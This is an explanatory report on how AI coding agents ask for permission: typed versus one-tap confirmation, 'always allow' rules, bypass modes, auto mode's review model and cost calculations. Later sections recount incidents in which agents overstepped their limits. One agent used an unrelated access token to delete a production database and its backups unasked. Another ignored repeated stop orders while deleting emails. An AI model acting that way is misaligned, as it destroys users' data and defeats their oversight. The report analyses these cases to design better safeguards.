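| Adelman and colleagues | One click | Random assignment | 16% |
| Adelman and colleagues | Retype initials, gender and age | Random assignment | 40% |
| Green and colleagues | Wait 2.5 seconds and confirm | Before and after, with inpatients as a comparison | 30%, then 25% after two years |
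| Lombardi and colleagues | Retype initials and birth year | Before and after | 35% |
| Salmasian and colleagues | Nothing, with a photograph on screen | Patients with and without photographs | 43% |
| Rzewnicki and colleagues | Nothing, with a photograph on screen | Patients with and without photographs | 40% |

None of these studies compared photographs with retyping directly, so they cannot show which works better. But if photographs are anywhere near as effective as retyping, they are better value. The Boston hospital spent less than $1,600 on equipment. The updated US guide that Weatherford and colleagues describe grades photographs "strong", meaning that studies have shown an improvement.

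Clearer names can help in the same way. Many hospitals used to record newborns as "Babygirl Jackson" or "Babygirl Jones" until the parents chose a name. Columbia University reports another before-and-after study, in which wrong-patient events fell by 36% in one newborn intensive care unit after it began including the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson". A programmer with projects called "billing" and "billing-test" has much the same problem, and giving one of them a very different name would add no work at each approval.

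### Correcting a slip and judging a risk

A clinician who opens the wrong record has made a slip, in Norman's sense. The clinician knows which patient needs the blood test and only needs a reminder, such as a photograph or a request for the patient's initials. They can recall the right answer in a second or two, without any medical judgement.

A programmer who asked to delete "billing-test" and sees a prompt to delete "billing" is in a similar position, because they already know enough to refuse. The hospital trial gives good reason to expect that typing the name would prevent more of these errors than a tap. It is hard to say how many more, because the clinicians chose the record themselves, while the programmer is checking the agent's choice.

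The comparison begins to fail when the instruction is vaguer. After a request to "delete the projects we no longer need", the programmer may have no particular project in mind when the prompt appears. If so, they have nothing to compare "old-reports" with when they retype it, and they may have to open the project to find out whether anyone still uses it.

Typed confirmation fails almost completely for a permission such as `python:*`, or for a script containing malicious code, because copying the text does not reveal the danger. In the security experiments, typing may have helped people notice a misspelled publisher, but the misspelling was in the text they typed.

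Typing a patient's initials does not prevent errors in an order placed for the right patient. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, examined 21.4 million orders from a single year. Clinicians withdrew 11,537 and placed them for another patient. They withdrew about ten times as many and then reordered for the same patient with a different detail, such as the dose, though not all of these were errors.

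Users can be asked about the purpose of an action instead of its target. Lambert (2022) tested alerts that prompted clinicians for the condition a drug was meant to treat. With the alerts, cases in which clinicians abandoned an order and placed it for a different patient rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders, but the alerts had little effect on how often clinicians withdrew orders already placed. Some clinicians may have realized that the drug made no sense for the patient on the screen because they knew what it was for. A programmer asked why an agent needs `python:*` would probably answer "to run the tests", which is true but does not reveal the danger.

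Clinicians in the retyping group also could not place an order without completing the check. Clinicians sometimes look for ways around restrictions that interfere with their work. To prevent mix-ups, some hospitals let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. Adelman's later trial found about the same error rate with this limit as without it. Weatherford and colleagues report that clinicians got around such limits by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally, and the updated guide no longer recommends the limits. A programmer can similarly avoid approval prompts by choosing "always allow".

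## Broad and standing permissions for AI agents

Choosing "always allow" can approve far more than the request on the screen. Suppose Claude Code is about to run a web project's tests with `npm test`. In Manual mode, which requires approval for most actions, Anthropic's documentation lists four options: the user can approve the command once, refuse it, approve it and switch to auto mode, or approve it and choose "don't ask again for: npm test *".

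Selecting "don't ask again" in Claude Code turns a narrow request into a standing permission. For example, the agent may propose one command, and Claude Code may suggest a slightly wider pattern that covers `npm test` followed by any other text. If the user accepts the pattern with one selection, every matching command then runs without a prompt, including in sessions started months later for a different task.

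The suggested pattern is still fairly narrow because it keeps "test", which specifies the npm command. `npm *` would also let the agent install software. People who write their own patterns can easily allow more than they meant to. Anthropic's example is `git * main`, which looks as if it applies only to a branch called "main" but also matches an option that makes Git start a program of the agent's choosing. A developer might write `devbox run *` to let the agent run a project's commands in a prepared environment, but the rule also covers `devbox run rm -rf .`, a command to delete the current folder.

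Outside the command line, users often can't use a pattern to narrow a standing permission. Zed offers patterns for some of its own tools, but for tools that connect the agent to outside services, such as GitHub, users can only allow the whole tool. Anthropic's browser extension offers "Always allow actions on this site". Google's coding agent has an "Always allow" option for "trusted, repeated workflows", according to the company's *Manage agent permissions*. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks*, an agent asks to email a brochure, and a user who picks "Always Allow" also approves every later email, regardless of attachment or recipient.

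| The agent asks to | The user picks | The agent can then, without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Run `npm test` | "don't ask again for: npm test *" | Run `npm test` with any additional text |
| Email a brochure to a customer | "Always Allow" for the email tool | Send any file to anyone |
| Take one action on a website | "Always allow actions on this site" | Take other actions on that site |
| Create an issue on GitHub | "Always" for that tool | Create issues in any project the connection reaches |

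According to Anthropic, if a user has started Claude Code with its bypass mode available, one of the "Yes" answers for approving a plan also turns off further prompts for the session.

### Where products ask for typing

None of the prompts described above makes the user type anything before granting a standing permission. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from Amazon Web Services for designers of AI products, reserves typing for irreversible actions on a single resource, such as deleting a database cluster. For these, the "Allow" button stays inactive until the user types a confirmation phrase. "Always allow" is a menu option beside "Allow this time" and "Allow for this chat", and it takes effect when the user clicks "Allow". A designer who follows this guidance would therefore let users, without typing anything, permanently trust a tool that could delete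 several databases.

Claude Code comes closest to typed confirmation when a user wants to allow an action that auto mode has blocked. According to Anthropic, the user can approve the action in a message that names the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. For a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, the user has to name the branch, so "you can force-push" is not enough. This is more demanding than retyping a displayed name because the user composes the text. However, the approval normally covers one action, so it guards against a single mistake but not against a broad rule.

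Bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts and nearly all other checks, also takes some deliberate effort to enter. A user can start it by typing the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, but can also save it as the default and avoid typing the option each time.

Claude Code's prompts have a text box where users can add a comment to a "Yes" or "No". Anthropic says the box is not available for answers that save a rule or allow an action for the rest of the session.

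### The rules that Claude Code users wrote

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created a rule that allowed some shell commands, according to Anthropic. For 5%, the rule allowed every shell command. Another 43% had a rule for a program such as Python or Node, which in effect also lets the agent run any code.

The two figures add up to 48%. The more natural reading is that both are shares of all active users, in which case nearly all of the 49.5% who wrote a rule wrote one with no real limit. If they are shares of the people who had a rule, about 24% of all users had a rule this broad. On either reading, rules written by hand were often broad.

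Many users had also found quicker ways to stop the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had either used bypass mode or picked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure counts a person who allowed `npm test *` the same as one who turned off every prompt, so it is a poor measure of how much people allowed. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is more informative, although a minority of heavy users could account for many of those sessions.

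Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code. While it is on, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, so that automatic review covers those commands too. It restores the rules when the user leaves auto mode. If a programmer switches to Manual mode to watch a delicate task more closely, their `python:*` rule takes effect again, and Python commands run without a prompt or automatic review.

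### Fixed choices in commercial agents

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares the choices that agents give their users. It covers 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions, mostly from academic papers, and five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

Four of the five commercial agents let users pick from a fixed set of options, such as "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings. None of the five let users describe a permission in their own words, although six of the 21 proposals do. Another three proposals let users write structured rules or code, and five predict the permissions from the task instead of asking the user to specify them.

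The options did not always work as their labels suggested. Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking when it was set to "Needs approval", and they reproduced this at least three times. Claude Cowork displayed a notice that permission to delete files in a folder would end with the task. But the permission was still active when they reopened the task, and they found no way to withdraw it within the app. Typed confirmation would not have prevented either problem, because the user's choice was clear and the product did something else.

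The researchers conclude that commercial agents tend to give users either frequent prompts or automatic review that they can barely control. These products change quickly, though. In June, the researchers found no way to approve ChatGPT's actions in advance, but it now offers "Allow low-risk actions".

### What people chose before the agent began

Yan's simulated day also tested whether people control an agent better if they set standing rules before it starts. All 113 participants supervised the same 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant.

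The remaining group first chose whether to automatically allow, be asked each time about, or never allow actions in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. All other actions ran without a prompt.

| | Approved each action | Had automatic review first | Set standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
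| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved at a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not clearly save time.

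Broad grants, set as "allow" rules, let through 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. Participants approved the other 133 themselves when the prompt appeared. Broad grants played a small part because hardly anyone made them. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow".

It is harder to explain why they approved so many. Part of the reason may be that people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the prompts went to more permissive people. That can't explain the whole 20-point gap, because the gap includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. Recruitment doesn't explain it either, since Yan later added 19 people to the standing-rules group without random assignment, but the gap was 25 points among those assigned at random. Perhaps choosing "ask" felt like enough of a precaution, though the experiment did not test this.

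Both attempts to access private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the task. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", which was reasonable because they did not know what the agent would request later. Under "ask" rules, participants were prompted 56 times to approve the kind of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of those requests.

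Yan's participants chose "allow" for 7% of their rules, while broad rules were common among Claude Code users. Timing may partly explain the difference. Yan's participants set their rules before any prompts had interrupted them, whereas a programmer usually decides about "always allow" in the middle of a task, perhaps after dozens of prompts. Someone who wants the prompts to stop is likely to choose a broader rule than someone planning ahead.

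### Why Yan's participants caught more than the testers

In Yan's study, people who approved each action had a catch rate of 59.6%, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. The study's short session probably explains little of this gap, because Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% even early on.

The high share of overreach could have made people more careful. If that were enough, the group with automatic review should have done best, because 70% of its prompts were overreach, but it refused slightly less overreach than the group with 39%. Going from one bad request in dozens to one in three might still make a large difference, even if further increases don't.

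Yan's participants were also much better prepared. The instructions compared their job to supervising a new assistant and asked them to answer carefully. Before starting, participants answered eight questions about what the assistant should do on its own. Five of these described the assistant doing something the user hadn't requested, such as buying an optional extra, posting publicly about the user, deleting an old record, or reading bank accounts or private messages.

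Six of the seven overreach actions closely resembled these examples. The exception was the call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved. This fits the idea that the questions taught people what to look for. However, the call was also the most harmless of the seven, and some users might have been glad of it. Excluding the call raises the catch rate to 68%.

Anthropic's testers had no such preparation, and neither does a programmer who sits down to fix a bug.

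### Permissions that are narrow enough to reuse

Developers often say they are comfortable giving agents limited permissions. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permissions, and 81.3% said they were more likely to grant access when its scope was clearly bounded, and 98.1% when it was read-only. When asked what they would change about their tools, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. One respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly.

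Only 22.4% of respondents said they refused blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time. When asked how they handled requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. These are volunteers describing their own habits, so their actual attention may well be lower.

In the interviews, one developer gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent broke no rule, because the permission covered every project in the workspace. A narrower permission would have prevented this without requiring more attention from the developer.

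*Options, Not Clicks* tests a system called ConLeash, which makes narrower permissions easier to grant. When an agent asks to search for pricing data, for example, the user can allow searches of the current file or of its parent folder. Later searches within that limit run without a prompt, but the user is prompted again for a search outside it.

In the study, 16 people each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary prompt that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". They chose a standing permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. They seem to have wanted standing permissions, as long as they could limit them.

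The participants may have been more careful than usual. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, yet participants seldom chose it in the ordinary version. The results cover people's choices and ratings, not how many harmful requests they caught.

The researchers then replayed 50 real sessions from six developers to see how often an agent went beyond what its user had approved. They found 291 such cases, including one where an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. "Always Allow" for a whole tool caught none of them, because it doesn't prompt the user again once granted. ConLeash caught 278, but that score overstates its performance, because the researchers labelled the cases using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, and many may have been harmless.

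In three further tasks, each participant typed a limit in ordinary language, such as never sending a tax form to other people, and ConLeash turned it into a rule. It correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits. The failures came from vague instructions such as "don't touch my photos". The typed text determined what the agent could do, so typing was useful whether or not it made anyone more attentive.

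### The case for typing before a broad grant

None of these experiments made people retype the scope of a standing permission, so the argument for requiring it relies on inference from other evidence. The argument starts with the fact that people would seldom have to type. In Bravo-Lillo's 2014 experiment, people who had to retype a line took about 13 seconds per box, even with practice. At that pace, a programmer who typed at each of 100 prompts a day would spend more than 20 minutes a day on them. If the programmer typed only for new standing permissions, and we assume for illustration that there were two a week, it would take less than half a minute a week.

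Showing permission prompts less often should also slow habituation, although they may have to be very rare. The students in Vance's app-store experiment saw fewer than five permission screens a day and still became less careful within three weeks.

A standing permission also deserves more attention than a single request because the user may not get another chance to object. If a few seconds of typing authorize hundreds of later actions, the effort per action is tiny.

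Wrongful refusals also matter less for broad and standing permissions. In the 2013 experiment with file permissions, retyping made people less likely to approve harmless requests as well as suspicious ones. That would be a serious drawback if the agent needed the approval to continue, but a programmer who gives up on a broad rule can still approve the command once and keep working.

Typing could help even people who do not read what they type. If `python -m pytest` takes one tap and `python *` requires typing a sentence, an impatient programmer has a reason to pick the narrower rule. The ConLeash results make this more plausible because participants readily chose limited permissions when the prompt offered them. The interface would have to suggest a narrow rule that covers the work, or the programmer would type the sentence.

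Requiring a typed phrase would also prevent some accidental approvals. According to Anthropic, in older versions of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab while adding a comment to a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. If approval had required a typed phrase, that keypress would not have granted it.

### The case against

The objections are also inferences, but usage data supports some of them. The people who created broad rules in Claude Code had generally gone to more trouble than tapping a button, and they still allowed any code to run. They either understood what `python:*` meant, in which case retyping it would not have changed their minds, or had written it without learning what it meant. These users may not be typical, since people who prefer narrow rules may just accept the ones Claude Code suggests, but typed confirmation would need to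 influence the people who create broad rules.

Showing users what a rule would allow might help them understand it better than having them copy the pattern, which doesn't reveal the rule's consequences. Zed's settings include a checker where users can test whether a rule covers a particular action. A prompt could similarly list a few commands that `python *` would permit, including one that deletes files.

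The benefit of typed confirmation also depends on what replaces the broad rule. Suppose an agent issues 20 harmful Python commands over a year. With a `python:*` rule in Manual mode, none of them produces a prompt. If having to type a confirmation deters the programmer from creating the rule, and they then do as well as Anthropic's testers, they will refuse two or three of the 20 while answering many harmless prompts. Automatic review with auto mode's 89% catch rate would stop about 18. Auto mode already sets the `python:*` rule aside without requiring typed confirmation.

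Effort may also drive people to turn off the prompts altogether. Anthropic describes sandboxes and the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag as two ways users escape prompt fatigue. It also reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions. These cases involve frequent prompts rather than an occasional text box, but someone creating a broad rule is often already tired of being asked.

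A quarter of sessions began in bypass mode, even though the start-up option for it has the word "dangerously" in its name. Nobody knows how many more would have done so if the option had a milder name, and users who saved the setting did not have to type it each time. A designer who requires a typed sentence for broad rules such as `python *` would need to make the setting that removes all prompts at least as hard to turn on, or users would have an easier way to permit everything. Claude Code also lets an organisation's administrators disable bypass mode.

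A direct test would randomly assign people who try to create a broad rule either to confirm it with one tap or to type its scope. The experimenter would record which rule each person ended up with, which harmful commands later ran without the person seeing them, and how many people turned off prompts in the following weeks. Counting only the people who gave up on the broad rule would make typing look successful even if all of them had switched to bypass mode.

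## Actions that never reach a confirmation screen

A confirmation screen protects only the actions that pass through it. Most online services also have an application programming interface (API), which lets other software, including agents, send them commands directly. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's live database through an API, and the founder complained that nobody had to type "DELETE" first.

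### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept the company's data with a hosting company called Railway. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this order of events:

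1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a version of the service used for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in the login details.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
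4. It sent Railway's API one command containing the token and the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the volume at once, and with it the production database that customers depended on.

The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups on the volume, so the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

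The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, though reports disagree about the date. Crane's post, shown in Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, is dated 25 April and places the deletion "yesterday afternoon". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. A report collected in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. That report probably used the date of the post by mistake.

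When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

### Could typing "DELETE" have stopped it?

A web page checks the typed text and only then sends a command to the service. The agent sent the command directly, so a text box on Railway's website would have made no difference.

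Railway could instead have made the API reject any deletion that did not include the word "DELETE". The agent would probably have read the error message, added the word and resent the command. Asking for the volume's name would have been little better, because the agent had already supplied the volume's identifier, which is much like typing its name, and that did not prevent the error. Retyping may help people because it takes time and attention, but a program can do it almost instantly.

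A rejection could still have helped by giving the agent information. Crane also wanted a warning that the volume contained production data. If the agent really believed it was deleting staging data, the warning might have changed its next step, although nothing would have forced it to stop.

Crane asks for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the action by text message or email. Some of these steps would be harder for an agent to complete than others.

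| What the service requires | Could the agent get past it alone? |
|---|---|
| Typing the name on the website | Yes, by using the API |
| The word "DELETE" in the API command | Yes, by adding the word |
| The volume's name in the API command | Yes, by looking up the name |
| A reply to an email | Yes, if it can use the owner's email account |
| An answer on a phone it cannot control | No |

A confirmation counts only if a person answers on a channel that the agent cannot write to and the service refuses to act until the answer arrives. Suppose an agent asks a hosting company to delete a project called "billing". The company holds the request and sends the project's name to the owner's phone, with a warning that customers are using the project. The company deletes the project only after the owner types "billing" on the phone, so the project stays in place if the owner ignores the message.

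The agent must also be unable to change the phone number or switch off the requirement. A token with full access to the account might let it do either. An agent that controls the owner's browser is also a problem, because it can fill in the text box on a website where the owner is signed in.

Crane does not say in the post whether Cursor was set to require approval before running commands. If it had required approval, the prompt would probably have shown the command as the agent wrote it, with a volume identifier beginning "3d2c42fb". Even someone who retyped that identifier could not have told from it that the volume held customers' data. Railway could have displayed the volume's name and the service that depended on it, so a prompt from Railway could have been more useful than one from Cursor.

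Asking a person every time would break a lot of ordinary automation, though. Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), explains that customers' scripts rely on the API to carry out commands immediately. A company whose scripts create and delete test databases every night cannot have someone type a name for each one.

### Telling an agent to ask first

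PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules. After the deletion, the agent quoted one that prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user had explicitly asked for them. The agent evidently still had access to the rule, but the rule did not prevent the deletion. Read literally, it also covered only Git, not a hosting company's storage.

Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta (Fortune, 2026), described another case in an account reproduced by Willison (2026). In February 2026, Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The same approach had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's software replaces a long conversation with a summary because the model can only take in a limited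 amount of text. The summary left out Yue's instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue messaged the agent from a phone, first asking what it was doing, then telling it not to do that, then to stop, and finally writing "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer hosting it. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

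Both the original rule and the orders to stop were messages to the model, and the outcome depended on whether the model followed them. Yan cites the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language does not necessarily enforce a limit.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation 100 times. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete, but to delete nothing until told to. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions.

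| | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule repeated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the rule remained (8%). The loss of the rule therefore explains most of the deletions. Even when the researchers repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent broke it in 13 sessions, perhaps partly because a summary could also misstate the task. In one session, the summary turned the request for suggestions into a request to delete promotional emails and spam.

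The model in this experiment is well behind the best ones available in December 2026, which may follow such rules more reliably, but the problem also occurs in real work with stronger models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary omitted 19% of the instructions overall, including 6.2% of those about what to build and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

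Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries tend to keep what the agent needs to continue the task. An agent can also work out from its files what it has been building, whereas a rule such as "don't touch billing" may exist only in the conversation. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the number of rules lost depends heavily on the model.

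Wang and colleagues built a tool that stores such rules separately and adds them back after each compaction. It preserved more than 90% of them. This makes an instruction much more likely to survive, but the model may still not follow it.

An enforced limit works even if the model has forgotten it. In Claude Code, for example, the program around the model enforces permission rules. Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt affect what Claude tries to do, not what Claude Code allows. Yue wanted only suggestions, so the agent could have done the whole job with permission to read emails but not delete them. It might still have lost the instruction and tried to delete something, but the attempt would have failed.

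The limit also has to cover every route to the action. A rule in the coding tool that blocked Railway's command-line program would not have stopped the agent's direct API call. A limit is therefore usually safest in the service that holds the data, because every route ends there.

### What the token allowed

Railway could have enforced such a limit through the token. Abdelwahab writes that an account token reaches everything in the owner's account, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one project. According to Railway's *Public API*, a project token works only in a single environment, such as staging. The agent found an account token, which has the broadest access. If it had found a project token for staging, Railway would have refused the command to delete production data.

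Crane complains that every token is "effectively root", meaning that it gives full control. This is an exaggeration, since narrower tokens existed, but none would have exactly fitted Crane's need for a token that could only change domains. The narrower tokens limit where software can act, not what it can do there.

An access token is a kind of standing permission, and the person creating one does see a screen. Crane says that Railway gave no warning that the token could delete volumes, and that PocketOS would never have stored it had they known. They may be surer of that in hindsight, but token creation is a more promising place for typed confirmation than the deletion itself. Someone who wanted a token for domains and had to type "delete any database" might well have looked for a narrower one. A plain list of what the token allowed might have been enough, without any typing.

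Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Railway plans to make clearer what each token can access, and Abdelwahab writes that a token's access should match its task. As of August 2026, Railway's tokens could still give more access than a task required. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asks for a read-only token to keep an agent from deleting production data. The accepted answer is that Railway has none and that the customer should instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive.

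Railway also offers a separate connection for AI tools, with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of actions, and access only to the projects the user chooses. Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that can be true only of what the agent does through that connection. If an old account token is still in a file on the computer, an agent can find it and call the API directly, as this one did.

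### A 48-hour delay

Railway's main remedy was to delay deletion. Its website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case owners changed their minds, while the API erased them immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups.

A delay before deletion became permanent would have helped PocketOS far more than a typed confirmation. Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which would have left plenty of time to undo it. A delay works whether a person, a script or an agent sends the command. Because nobody has to read anything at the moment of deletion, it also avoids the habituation that Raskin and Norman had in mind when they argued for undo.

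A 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on a Friday, the delay ends at 6 pm on Sunday, before most offices reopen. A company would quickly notice that its booking system was missing, but it might go months without looking for an archive of old invoices. A message to the owner when the countdown begins would help, provided the agent cannot delete it. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay.

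Delaying deletion has drawbacks, though they are fairly small compared with losing a production database. A customer who deletes a file because it contains stolen passwords wants it gone immediately, and someone has to pay for the storage in the meantime.

### What undo cannot bring back

Railway can reverse a deletion because it still has the data. Once an agent has sent an email, the recipient has a copy that the sender usually cannot remove. Some email programs offer an "undo" button, which generally works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it. An agent's outgoing messages could be held longer, though an hour's delay would make the agent useless for a quick exchange.

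Disclosing data is even harder to undo. If an agent posts a customer's medical history, no one can make it private again. If it posts a password, the owner can change it, but anyone who used the password in the meantime may already have copied the files it protected.

Payments can sometimes be reversed. A shop may cancel an order it has not shipped, and a card company may reverse a charge, but the buyer depends on their cooperation and may wait weeks for the money. For most payments, the chance of a refund is therefore a poor substitute for approval beforehand.

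Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user could cancel. The same design is risky for a payment or an email to a customer, because if the user is away from the screen, the action goes ahead without anyone having agreed to it. For irreversible actions, the service should wait for an answer and treat silence as a refusal.

Losing data can cause harm even if the data is later recovered. PocketOS got its data back, but the rental firms had already spent a Saturday serving customers without their records.

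## When to ask for typing, a tap or nothing

Typing slows people down on every request, but it only helps on the harmful ones. Whether it is worth having therefore depends on how often requests are harmful, how much damage they do, and how people respond to the text box.

Let q be the share of requests that are harmful and L the loss when one goes ahead. The catch rate is c, so a harmful request gets through with probability 1 − c. A harmless request is worth V, and people wrongly refuse a share r of them. T is the cost of the extra time typing takes. With 0 marking the tap and 1 marking typing, the average cost per request is:

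- with a tap, qL(1 − c₀) + (1 − q)Vr₀
- with typing, qL(1 − c₁) + (1 − q)Vr₁ + T

Typing is the cheaper of the two when

qL(c₁ − c₀) > (1 − q)V(r₁ − r₀) + T

The left side is the harm that typing prevents. The right side is the useful work it stops, plus the time it takes.

### The rule with real refusal rates

The 2013 file-permission experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues measured both correct and wrongful refusals. Retyping raised the catch rate, c, from 49% to 93% and the wrongful refusal rate, r, from 43% to 77%. From the exact counts, the increases are 0.435 and 0.340. The money values have to be invented, so suppose a harmless request is worth $5 and typing costs $0.50, which is 20 seconds of a programmer's time at $90 an hour.

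If 1% of requests are harmful, the right side is 0.99 × $5 × 0.340 + $0.50, or about $2.18. Dividing by 0.01 × 0.435 gives a break-even loss of about $502. Typing is worthwhile if a harmful request would do more damage than that; otherwise, a tap is better. If only 0.1% of requests are harmful, typing costs nearly the same but has a tenth of the benefit, so the break-even loss rises to about $5,055.

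| Refusal rates used | Break-even loss if 1% of requests are harmful | If 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| File-permission experiment | $502 | $5,055 |
| The same, if a wrongful refusal costs nothing | $115 | $1,150 |
| Software-installation experiment | $241 | $2,417 |

Wrongful refusals account for $1.68 of the $2.18, so the break-even loss falls sharply when a refusal costs nothing. Typing raised the catch rate by only 29 percentage points in the software-installation experiment, but the break-even loss is still lower there because typing discouraged almost no one from installing the harmless software.

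These figures are rough. The typing groups had only 28 and 30 people, so sampling error alone could put the $502 anywhere from about $300 to $860. More importantly, the participants were paid a dollar to review a game, and nobody has measured c and r for typed confirmation of an AI agent's requests.

A designer who can't estimate q can start from the size of the loss and work out how common harmful requests must be for typing to be worthwhile. With the file-permission figures and a worst plausible loss of $50,000, the threshold is about one harmful request in 10,000. A small company that couldn't survive the loss should ask for typing even if harmful requests are rarer than that, because the calculation averages the loss over many requests, and a company can't spread out a loss that ruins it.

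### Habituation and users who switch prompts off

The rule treats each prompt as if it were the only one, but every prompt also affects how closely people read the next. If repetition cut typing's advantage in the catch rate to a tenth, the $502 would become about $5,020. A designer who applies the rule separately to fifty kinds of request could end up with fifty typed prompts that are close to useless together, even though each would be worthwhile alone.

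Some people will also respond to typing by turning off the prompts, which drops their catch rate to zero. Based on the file-permission figures, typing would lose its advantage over a tap if 47% of users did this. But those figures come from people seeing one unfamiliar box. If typing raised the catch rate only from the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers to, say, 20%, it would lose its advantage if 32% turned off the prompts. The share that would make typing worse than a tap overall is lower still, because people who turn off prompts also lose protection for every other action.

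### Handing the decision to software

Automatic review avoids both problems by not asking the user, but its design still has to balance catching harmful actions against wrongly refusing safe ones. Anthropic describes an early version of auto mode that let the agent read files, search text and edit files inside the project without review. The user can inspect those edits later in the version history. All other actions, including shell commands and web requests, went to a model that saw the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

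The first stage of the review, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of real overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage, a slower check of the actions the filter flagged, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic preferred the extra misses to the extra wrongful blocks. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the quick filter alone would wrongly block about 780 more harmless actions for each extra harmful one it stopped.

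When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running where no user can answer, it stops.

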